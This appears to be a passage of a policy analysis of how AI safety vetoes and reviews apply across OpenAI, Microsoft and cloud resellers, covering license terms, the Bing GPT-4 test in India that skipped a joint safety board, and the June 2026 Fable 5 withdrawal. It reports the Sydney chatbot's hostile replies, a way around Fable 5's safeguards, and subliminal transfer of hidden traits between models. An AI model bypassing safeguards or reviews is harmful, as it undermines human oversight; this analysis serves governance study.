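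Microsoft has been building alternatives to OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft as free to compete directly with OpenAI. As of early December 2026, the companies don't appear to have announced any further amendment.

### Who sets the guardrails

The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" doesn't identify who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI decides, the SSC could have real influence over Microsoft, because it could tell OpenAI which safeguards to insist on. If Microsoft decides, the phrase may add nothing to the policies Microsoft already has. The contract could also give the decision to both companies jointly, or leave a court to decide what a reasonable company would do.

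Even if OpenAI chooses the guardrails, they may not include a halt on release. The word usually means measures such as filters, monitoring and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. These affect how a company offers a model, while the SSC can also decide that OpenAI may not offer it at all. Microsoft could install every safeguard OpenAI asked for and then release a model that the SSC had stopped OpenAI from releasing.

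The phrase also applies only to post-AGI models. Nobody has published a similar condition for earlier models, which could also be dangerous and are the ones Microsoft has been selling.

How the guardrails can be enforced also depends on whether they are written as conditions of the license or only as promises in it. A US appeals court drew this distinction in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about open-source software for model railroads. A licensee who breaks a condition is using the work without permission and may be infringing copyright, so the owner can ask a court to order them to stop, whereas one who only breaks a promise will more often just owe money.

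OpenAI would therefore be in a much stronger position if the guardrails were a condition of the license. But *Jacobsen* concerned code that people had written, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which an automated process produces. OpenAI might therefore have to rely on trade secret law or on a specific right to suspend the license.

It is also unclear whether the guardrails survived the April 2026 amendment. Terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force, so their absence from a short announcement doesn't show that the companies removed them. Even if the guardrails did survive, they may never apply. They covered "models post-AGI", and if no one now has the job of determining when AGI has arrived, no model may ever officially fall into that category.

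### What Microsoft could do with a halted model

Suppose OpenAI trains a model for ChatGPT, and tests show that it can break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The SSC halts the release. OpenAI's engineers keep using the model internally, under close supervision, to look for flaws in OpenAI's own software.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights would depend on what OpenAI intended the model for. Because OpenAI built it for the public, it might still count as an ordinary model, which Microsoft has a license to use through 2032. Or the halt might turn it into a model for internal use only, making it research IP, which Microsoft would have rights to through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI. Either way, Microsoft would have some rights to a model that the SSC considered too dangerous to release.

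The published terms specify how long the research rights last but not which uses they allow. At a minimum, Microsoft could probably study how OpenAI built the model. It might also be able to run the model for its own staff or use it to help train its own models.

A right to sell the model seems less likely, since OpenAI defined research IP as confidential methods and Microsoft's rights to it end earlier than its rights to models and products. But use by Microsoft's staff would still be large-scale deployment, because the company had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025.

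OpenAI could perhaps use the research category to protect itself. If it is free to decide what a model is for, it could respond to a halt by reclassifying the model as internal, which might end Microsoft's right to sell it. Microsoft would have good reason to object, because OpenAI could also reclassify its best commercial models to keep them to itself. A carefully written contract would settle who classifies a model and whether the classification can change after training.

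Microsoft would also need a copy of the model's weights. OpenAI has trained many of its models on Microsoft's computers, but storing a customer's files doesn't give a cloud company permission to open them. A halt would keep Microsoft from getting the weights if OpenAI has to deliver them only when it releases the model, but if OpenAI has to deliver them when training ends, Microsoft could have them before the SSC meets. The published terms contain no delivery schedule, though for a halted model the schedule may matter more than anything else in the license.

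### Derived models

Microsoft has already released small language models, the Phi family, that it trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) describes GPT-4 as the main teacher of the earlier Phi models and reports that Phi-4 surpassed it on science and mathematics questions.

Microsoft then published Phi-4's weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4. Phi-4 is small and shows no sign of being dangerous, but no one could recall a more capable model released the same way.

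Suppose Microsoft uses a new OpenAI model to write training data for a model of its own, and the SSC halts the OpenAI model a month later. An order that names only the OpenAI model wouldn't cover Microsoft's, even if Microsoft had agreed to obey such orders. Microsoft's model might be safe, since training on another model's outputs passes on some abilities and not others. Someone would have to test it for the problem that led the SSC to halt the original.

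Checking the training data for dangerous material might not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers with no apparent connection to the trait. A second model trained on the numbers picked up the same liking. This happened when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones. Microsoft could create the same situation by further training an OpenAI model it already held on the outputs of a newer model from the same base.

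The compute thresholds offer little protection against dangerous derived models. They applied to models that Microsoft built in pursuit of AGI, and fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute than training a leading model from scratch. Microsoft could produce a dangerous derived model and stay well below any threshold of the size OpenAI described.

A contract could extend the veto to derived models by covering any model that started from OpenAI's weights or trained on OpenAI's outputs. The rule about weights would be fairly easy to apply, but the one about outputs would be much harder, because ChatGPT has written so much of the text online that almost any new language model will have trained on some of it.

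A more workable rule might cover only models that Microsoft had deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, and block their release until Microsoft had tested them for the problem that caused the halt. OpenAI would have to tell Microsoft what the problem was, and Microsoft would have to reveal how it had trained its models. Neither would find this easy, because the two companies now compete.

Research IP creates an even less visible connection. Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods to train a model without OpenAI's weights or outputs, and outsiders would have no obvious way to tell that the two companies' models were related. If the SSC had halted an OpenAI model because the training method itself produced deceptive behavior, Microsoft's model might have the same fault.

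### Why the license may be safer than it looks

The public knows the current terms from two blog posts, which list them in a few bullet points. The contract itself is almost certainly much longer, since even the 2019 version was 36 pages long and covered only one year's rights to one model. Lawyers would be unlikely to leave "appropriate safety guardrails" undefined in a contract this valuable. The full text could well include required tests, a duty to warn the other company about dangers and a right to suspend a model.

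Terms like these are common in other industries. When one drug company licenses a medicine to another, the two normally sign a separate agreement to share reports of side effects, and many such licenses let a company stop a trial or withdraw the drug if it proves harmful. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models before release, but Microsoft later tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

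Microsoft's possession of a model also doesn't prove that it may release the model whenever it likes. The license might cover only models that OpenAI has already released, or require OpenAI's agreement to each launch. Bing ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, so in early 2023 the license can't have strictly required OpenAI to release a model first. But Altman appeared at the Bing launch, which suggests the two companies had agreed on it. There is no public case of Microsoft launching a model that the SSC had halted.

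Still, if OpenAI had a right to halt Microsoft's releases, the companies would probably have announced it. The October list was detailed enough to mention that Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. It also said OpenAI could now release the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", so the companies evidently know how to make a release depend on what a model can do. A right to halt Microsoft's releases would have been at least as newsworthy, and OpenAI had good reason to publicize one while two attorneys general were examining its commitments to safety. The contract seems likely to give "guardrails" some definite meaning, but less likely to give the SSC a veto over the models Microsoft sells today.

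The full contract may become public if OpenAI lists its shares on the stock market, which Axios reported in April 2026 that it was considering doing late that year. US securities rules generally require a company that lists its shares to file its most important contracts, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would almost certainly be one of them. OpenAI could ask to keep some passages confidential, but it would have to describe the main risks to its business, including any power Microsoft has to sell a model that OpenAI's own committee had stopped.

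## A shared review board and the GPT-4 test in India

A developer that can't order a partner to halt a release can try to set up a review board that both companies agree to obey. OpenAI and Microsoft created a similar body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), in 2021. In late 2022, Microsoft let some people in India use an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it.

### How a shared veto works

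Under a shared veto, the developer and the partner each promise not to release certain models until a joint body approves them. Unlike the SSC's veto, this one binds the partner, because the partner has agreed to it. In exchange, the developer gives up some control, since the partner can delay its launches. Some of the people judging a model also work for a company that is waiting to sell it.

Whether either company can block the other's releases depends largely on the voting rule. Suppose each company appoints three members. If a release needs four votes, either company's members can block the other's launch. If it takes four votes to stop a release, neither company can stop the other alone, and the model is released after a 3–3 split. The companies also have to decide what happens before the board votes, and whether a trial with a few thousand users counts as a release.

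Even a joint board with a strong voting rule wouldn't give a developer's safety committee a veto over the partner, because the developer's management would normally choose the developer's representatives on the board. The committee would also need the power to tell those representatives how to vote. This problem didn't arise in 2022 because OpenAI didn't set up the SSC until 2024.

### What Microsoft has published about the board

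*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the British government's November 2023 AI safety summit, gives the fullest official description of the board. The two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and models that crossed them needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably means building the model into a product, such as a search engine.

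Staff prepared documents for the board on how the companies had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. The evidence could include outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered "capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add safeguards and test whether they worked.

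Microsoft's account omits most of the information needed to establish that the board had a veto. It doesn't give the thresholds, the members, the voting rule or any procedure for overruling a decision. Microsoft used the word "review", which is weaker than approval, though its spokesman later described the board as approving things. The press reports and testimony about India don't provide the missing details.

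It is also unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and the terms the companies published in October 2025 don't mention a joint review, though the board may continue under an unannounced agreement.

### The test

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, a spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023. The chatbot's code name was Sydney. OpenAI shared the model that became GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and by November Microsoft was testing the Bing chatbot in India and Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Sometime in 2022, Microsoft began mixing answers from the new model into Bing for a small group of users in India.

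Some users in India had alarming conversations with the chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that it told one user, "You are alone and powerless", and called a threat to share screenshots futile. Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative on the forum asked whether one such complaint was about Bing. Semafor reported that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said in February 2023 that nobody had complained, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The chatbot's replies may not have come from GPT-4, since Microsoft's tests also included older models.

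The DSB found out about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI at the time. He said the DSB then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely, which Microsoft did in February 2023.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test separately. In December 2022 Altman briefed them for hours without mentioning it. As director Tasha McCauley was leaving the briefing, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The New Yorker described the scene in its April 2026 investigation of Altman, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes.

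The public found out in June 2024, when The New York Times published Kokotajlo's account (Roose, 2024). Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the paper that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and told readers not to expect any jaw-dropping allegations.

After the article appeared, about a year and a half after the test, Microsoft withdrew its denial. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight" using an early version of what became GPT-4. (A flight is Microsoft's term for an experiment on some of a product's users.) He confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand and said the board had approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still has only the denial.

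### Where the accounts differ

Microsoft, Roose and summaries of Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, all describe the board as joint. Reports from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 tend to treat it as OpenAI's. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls it "the company's" board, and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, refers to "OpenAI's safety board" when describing the testimony of Helen Toner, another former director. Toner said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

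This difference matters because Microsoft could argue that an internal OpenAI rule never applied to it. But Microsoft itself described the board as joint months before the India test became a scandal, and reporters summarizing a day of testimony could easily have shortened the description.

In his first statement, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the early 2023 release, but Microsoft had dated the joint process to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed. Shaw may have been wrong, as he was in the rest of the statement. Or the board of late 2022 may have been a looser arrangement than the one Microsoft described a year later, and the rule that Microsoft broke may then have been looser too.

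The New Yorker says that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT without "completing" a required review, which could mean that a review had begun. Microsoft later said that the model was an early GPT-4 and that there had been no prior review. Microsoft's statement seems more reliable on both points, since the company had checked its records and was admitting something embarrassing.

The accounts of Altman's role are harder to reconcile. Two summaries draw on an excerpt from Hagey's book that The Wall Street Journal published in March 2025. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. In *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he only failed to tell the directors about it. If he gave permission in advance, Microsoft could reasonably have thought it had OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI's chief executive shares the blame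 for bypassing the board. If he heard about the test afterward, Microsoft acted alone. There doesn't seem to be enough public evidence to tell which happened.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI advised against the test. Madhyamam's article on the New Yorker investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reports that it did, but the New Yorker's passage on India doesn't mention any such advice. The claim may come from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. That warning concerned the wider launch, not the test in India.

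If that report is right, the wider launch went ahead despite OpenAI's worries. OpenAI's members of the DSB either couldn't block it or chose not to, and Altman's appearance at the launch suggests the latter. According to the same Journal report, as relayed by the Lokmat Times, a few Microsoft teams had access to the model's code and weights, so OpenAI might have struggled to stop Microsoft by other means.

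*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (Business Insider, 2026) seems to combine two events in its account of McCauley's testimony. It reports that she described a false claim by Altman that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review "before its launch in India". But OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after the India test. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey treats the GPT-4 Turbo claim and the India test as separate incidents, and the Piedmont Exedra's report of the same day in court discusses GPT-4 Turbo without mentioning India.

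GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's own release. If Altman did try to avoid the joint board's review of it, as Hagey reports, then OpenAI, like Microsoft, treated the board as optional. A developer that tries to avoid a review itself will have trouble insisting that its partner wait for one.

### Did it matter that GPT-4 was fairly safe?

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI, testified that the model Microsoft tested did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the example the test set. She said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, made much the same argument, saying that if a model needs a safety review, the review has to happen. TechCrunch reported both remarks.

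The India test is weak evidence about whether Microsoft would release a model over an explicit objection, and nobody has shown that it ever did so. People may skip formalities when they think little is at stake, and Microsoft might have behaved differently if the board had just found that GPT-4 could help someone build a weapon.

But it is much better evidence about what happens before anyone objects, which is when a review is supposed to take place. In late 2022 nobody could be sure that GPT-4 was fairly safe. OpenAI had finished training it in August, was still testing it and improving its safety training, and didn't release it until March 2023. Part of the DSB's job was to find out what a model could do, so a company that skips this step because the model seems harmless is assuming what the review was meant to establish.

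Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that the test itself did lasting damage, because records of it entered the training data of later models and Sydney plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. That could be true of Sydney in general, but its best-known conversations took place in February 2023, after the wider launch, which Microsoft says had approval, so the posts from India probably account for very little of the effect.

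The stronger complaint is that nobody seems to have learned much from the test. When Sydney's conversations made headlines in February, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a good argument for small trials with real users, but Microsoft had already run one, and users had reported hostile replies on its forum. If the DSB had approved the trial in advance, it could have limited the number of users, then asked for and read their complaints before deciding on the wider launch.

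### Evasion, confusion or a rule without a penalty

Microsoft may have avoided the board on purpose. It wanted to challenge Google in search, and a review could have delayed it by weeks. It didn't announce the test, and in 2024 it at first denied that the test had happened. If it did avoid the board deliberately, it would have broken a better-written promise too. To enforce a review, OpenAI would have needed physical control over the model, for instance by running it on systems that Microsoft couldn't operate or by withholding the weights until the board had approved.

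The evidence also fits a failure of coordination, which seems the more likely cause. Microsoft had been running chat experiments in India for about two years, so an engineer on the Bing team may have seen adding a new model to one of them as routine work rather than the first release of GPT-4. The executive in charge of Bing didn't know about complaints on his company's forum, and Microsoft's spokesman apparently didn't know which model the company had used. A company hiding a deliberate breach would have had little reason to reverse its denial so quickly, unless it expected someone to produce proof.

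This kind of confusion is fairly easy to fix. The agreement could state that any use by people outside the two companies counts as a release, however few they are. Microsoft could set up its experiment software to block any new OpenAI model that has no record of the board's approval. It could also keep a log of which model answered which users and let OpenAI inspect it. With such a log, the board wouldn't have had to learn about the test from reports of a chatbot's strange behavior.

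Whatever the cause, breaking the rule doesn't seem to have carried any penalty. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that "It just was kind of completely ignored". He could have meant the review or the breach, and the description fits both. The board's only known response was to approve the test later. It may have looked carefully at the model and found nothing wrong, but by then a refusal would have meant admitting that Microsoft had already exposed the public to an unsafe system. Approving a test after it has started also teaches product teams that they can launch without waiting for approval.

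The lack of a penalty matters under either explanation, because it gives people less reason to fear evading the board and, when they are busy, less reason to check whether they need a review. This case doesn't establish that shared vetoes don't work, since the board may never have had a veto. But GPT-4 still reached users in India before the review, even though Microsoft had agreed to the process, helped to design it and publicly described it as a safeguard.

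### The consequences for Microsoft

There is no public record of OpenAI fining Microsoft, suspending its access to a model or delaying the next one. About two months after the test, the companies signed their $10 billion agreement, which widened Microsoft's license. In its October 2023 paper, Microsoft used Bing Chat as an example of careful release. Its account of that release described rounds of testing before the limited preview but did not mention the trial in India.

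The India deployment had its clearest consequence at OpenAI, where TechCrunch lists it among the red flags that led the nonprofit's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The directors mainly complained that he hadn't kept them informed, and the test was one of several examples. Microsoft then worked to restore him, and he was back within days. Campbell signed the staff letter calling for his return. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety.

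OpenAI was in a poor position to punish Microsoft even if it had wanted to. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so a serious dispute could have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. A penalty would have been more credible if the contract had imposed it automatically, for instance by pausing Microsoft's right to use a model in new products until the board had finished its review. OpenAI's management then wouldn't have had to decide, while negotiating for $10 billion, whether to start a dispute over a small test in India.

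## Cloud resale: who runs the model and whose rules apply

Many businesses use AI models through the cloud company that already sells them computing and storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models through a service called Bedrock. Microsoft sells them through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud, and Google Cloud has a similar service. The customer picks a model from a catalog and pays for it on its usual cloud bill.

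A customer can't easily tell from the bill whether the cloud company runs the model (partner-run hosting) or the developer does (developer-run hosting). Whichever company runs the model would have to carry out a safety committee's halt.

### One request, two routes

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio buys its models through Foundry. The company uses its claims software to send a model photographs of a damaged roof and ask whether hail could have caused the damage.

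If the insurer has chosen an OpenAI model, Microsoft handles the whole request. The insurer has accepted Microsoft's terms, including a code of conduct. Its request goes to Microsoft's servers, which run Microsoft's copy of the model. Microsoft's filters check the question and the answer for harmful content. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse and may select some of the insurer's traffic for review, mostly by software but sometimes by Microsoft's employees. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI can't see the prompts or answers, and the models don't interact with any service that OpenAI operates.

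If the SSC orders a halt that afternoon, OpenAI can withdraw the model from ChatGPT and from its own API. But the insurer's software will keep getting answers until Microsoft turns the model off.

If the insurer has chosen Claude, it still logs in and is billed through Azure, but Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and Anthropic operates the service in both. The insurer has agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's safety systems check the traffic and keep flagged content for Anthropic to review. Anthropic can stop the model from answering requests without waiting for Microsoft.

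When Claude runs on Azure's machines, Microsoft could refuse to host the service, but it could not easily keep the service running against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure when customers buy them through Foundry.

### Bedrock and Google Cloud

On Bedrock, AWS runs the models of both developers. OpenAI's models use Bedrock's own inference engine, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS puts each developer's models in an account that the developer can't access.

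A hosting arrangement like Bedrock's can be much narrower than Microsoft's license. AWS runs the models, but its engineers aren't free to use them as they like. AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", a design meant to keep its staff away from customers' data, with exceptions for detecting abuse. It also advertises protection for the model weights.

One company can run a model while another sets the rules for using it. Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, so customers there accept its commercial terms and usage policy, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out. Those terms let Anthropic suspend a customer who breaks the policy, even though AWS runs the model.

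AWS offers a second route to Claude, called Claude Platform on AWS. AWS describes it as Anthropic's "native platform experience", so Anthropic probably runs it. If so, two AWS customers could use the same Claude model under different kinds of hosting.

Google Cloud seems closer to Bedrock. According to SecurityBrief, Google supplies and manages the computing for Claude, and an answer on the Microsoft Q&A forum also describes Claude as running fully on Google's infrastructure. It is less clear who reviews suspicious traffic there.

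| Service | Who runs the model | Who checks for misuse | Who keeps the logs | Whose terms the customer accepts | Who can turn the model off for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days | AWS's, plus any attached to the model | AWS |
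| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, alongside safeguards that Anthropic designed | AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, with some exemptions | Anthropic's and AWS's | AWS, at Anthropic's request |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably Google |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Azure's machines or its own | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

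Bedrock's logs follow the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These arrangements change often, and the rules for Claude on Bedrock changed at least once between June and September 2026.

### The Pentagon's use of Azure OpenAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI then removed the general ban on military use but kept a rule against using its service to develop weapons or harm people.

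In March 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was testing OpenAI's models through Azure while the ban was in force. OpenAI and Microsoft both told Wired that OpenAI's policies had never applied to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells the models.

Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms of service, but didn't specify when the Pentagon gained access. The government didn't approve the service for top secret work until 2025.

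If the companies are right, the arrangement that Gizmodo calls an apparent workaround did not evade any rule. The Pentagon was Microsoft's customer and had to follow Microsoft's terms. OpenAI's policy covered people who used OpenAI's own services, though the public could easily have thought it covered the models wherever they were sold.

It isn't publicly known what the Pentagon tested, or whether OpenAI knew about it and objected. The experiments may have been routine, such as summarizing procurement documents. But the ban was worded broadly enough to cover much office work for a military, so the Pentagon would have had trouble running the same tests as a direct OpenAI customer.

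The route through Microsoft became more important after the ban ended. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data analysis company Palantir agreed to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to US defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). OpenAI later made its own agreements with the Pentagon. Government customers can now also use OpenAI's models through Bedrock in AWS's government regions.

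OpenAI's geographic limits also seem to have applied only to its own services. In June 2024 it told developers in China, a country it doesn't officially serve, that it would start blocking their access to its API the next month. The Information reported in July that Microsoft's customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure.

### How a usage policy differs from a veto

The Pentagon case is direct evidence only about the usage policy, which limits what customers may do with a model that is already on sale. A safety veto, by contrast, determines whether the model goes on sale.

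It does suggest that OpenAI's rules don't automatically come with its models. A rule that OpenAI set for its own users didn't apply on Azure unless Microsoft adopted it, and the same would probably be true of an order from the SSC.

Microsoft already had a code of conduct for its customers, so it didn't need OpenAI's as well. But it had no equivalent substitute for an OpenAI decision to halt a model, which gave the two companies more reason to negotiate a specific term for that. In 2023 they shared the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) even though they kept separate usage policies. The lack of a shared usage policy is therefore weak evidence about whether they had agreed on a way to stop a release.

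Usage rules matter more directly when a committee approves a model with conditions. Suppose the SSC allows the release of a model that is unusually good at biology, provided that OpenAI checks the identity of anyone who asks for detailed laboratory help and watches for suspicious patterns. On Azure, Microsoft controls who signs up and monitors what they do. If the conditions don't apply there, Microsoft's customers get the model without the safeguards the SSC required.

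Anthropic has tried to solve this problem by attaching conditions to its most capable models. AWS (2026) says that Anthropic designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model". Covered Models are subject to extra policies on data retention, safety review and access "wherever they're offered". In practice this works much like a flow-down clause, although the contracts behind it aren't public.

An earlier version of this approach applied at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant Copilot. When GitHub offered Fable 5 in June 2026, it told customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, programs that detect harmful use. To use the model, business customers had to turn it on, which counted as acknowledging the retention requirement, according to GitHub (2026). Other Claude models in Copilot continued without such retention.

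These conditions make it more plausible that a developer could also get partners to accept a halt. Anthropic persuaded several large companies to impose an unpopular rule on their own customers, apparently because they wanted the model. However, the companies agreed to the rule before launch, because they could not sell the model otherwise. A halt after launch would cost them revenue they were already earning.

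### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order has been the best public test of whether cloud companies can withdraw a model quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Bedrock, Google Cloud and GitHub Copilot all announced Fable 5 that day.

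*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Pingoru, a site that tracks outages, preserves the notice in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). The word "asked" fits how Bedrock works, since AWS, not Anthropic, runs the models there.

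The notice doesn't give the time AWS actually cut off access. GitHub's announcement has an editor's note, also dated June 12, reporting that GitHub had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot that day.

The timing on the other two clouds isn't public. On Foundry, Anthropic could presumably turn off the models itself, since it runs them on its own infrastructure. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft went ahead with the general launch of Claude on Foundry on June 29, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

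Google doesn't seem to have announced when it removed Fable 5. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), has no note about the withdrawal. But Anthropic later listed Google Cloud among the places where it needed to restore access, so the model must have become unavailable there.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products on July 1 and promised to bring it back to the three clouds "as quickly as possible", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In a post citing Anthropic's announcement, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the model would return to Bedrock the next day.

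The episode is good evidence that partner-run hosting doesn't make a fast recall technically difficult. AWS announced the revocation within hours, on a Friday evening, and it covered every region. A well-prepared cloud company could probably do the same if a safety committee ordered it.

It is much weaker evidence about whether a partner would obey such an order. AWS had strong legal reasons to cooperate with an export control directive, and a committee's decision has no comparable force over it. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it, and they could switch to an older Claude model.

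Amazon had also helped start the process. The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with a senior administration official (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). AWS was therefore unlikely to resist the withdrawal, so a better test would involve a partner that thought the developer's committee was too cautious.

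Anthropic's contract with customers on Bedrock is also clearer about legal orders than about safety halts. The August 2025 version lets Anthropic immediately suspend any part of the service that the law prohibits it from providing. Anthropic can also suspend service over "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". That may not cover a newly discovered ability to design pathogens, which would be a risk from the model and not obviously a risk to the service. Otherwise, Anthropic can end the contract for any reason, but it must give 30 days' notice.

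A court or arbitrator might read the suspension clause broadly, and few customers would likely sue over a model that Anthropic had publicly called dangerous. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that lets it suspend a model whenever its own safety process requires. That would protect Anthropic from customers' claims, but AWS would still need a duty to carry out the suspension.

Revoking access also leaves the weights in place. AWS may have kept its copy of Fable 5 throughout the suspension, which would have made the service easier to restore. But if a committee decided to withdraw a model permanently, it would want the developer to have the right to make the cloud company delete its copies and prove it.

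### The case for buying through a cloud

Amazon's part in the withdrawal is also an argument for resale. A cloud company with its own security researchers may find a problem that the developer missed and can be stricter than the developer's committee.

Anthropic disputed how serious this problem was. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Herzog explained in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic on the improved safeguards.

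Cloud companies also look for misuse every day. Microsoft filters requests to OpenAI's models as they arrive, and it can limit or suspend customers who repeatedly abuse the models. It also tests customers' fine-tuned models and records whether each is fit to deploy. AWS can question customers about suspicious activity and suspend those who don't answer. These companies already know who their business customers are, and they can see activity across a customer's account that the developer of one model can't.

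Cloud providers' monitoring has gaps, however. Microsoft lets some customers apply for an exemption from human review and the data storage that review requires, though automated checks may continue. Customers with very sensitive work have the most reason to apply, and some of that work could be dangerous if it went wrong. OpenAI can't monitor these customers instead, because it doesn't see their traffic.

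Many customers want a cloud provider between them and the model developer. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that this separation had made Bedrock valuable. If the developer can read the data anyway, he wrote, Bedrock is just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

Farris was objecting to Anthropic's original terms for Fable 5. Customers on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review some of them. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many exchanges. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask a hundred questions that each look harmless.

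Some objections were practical. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a healthcare customer who had a legal agreement with AWS for handling patients' data but none with Anthropic. A German user called the data-sharing requirement a deal breaker. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft also balked at the policy.

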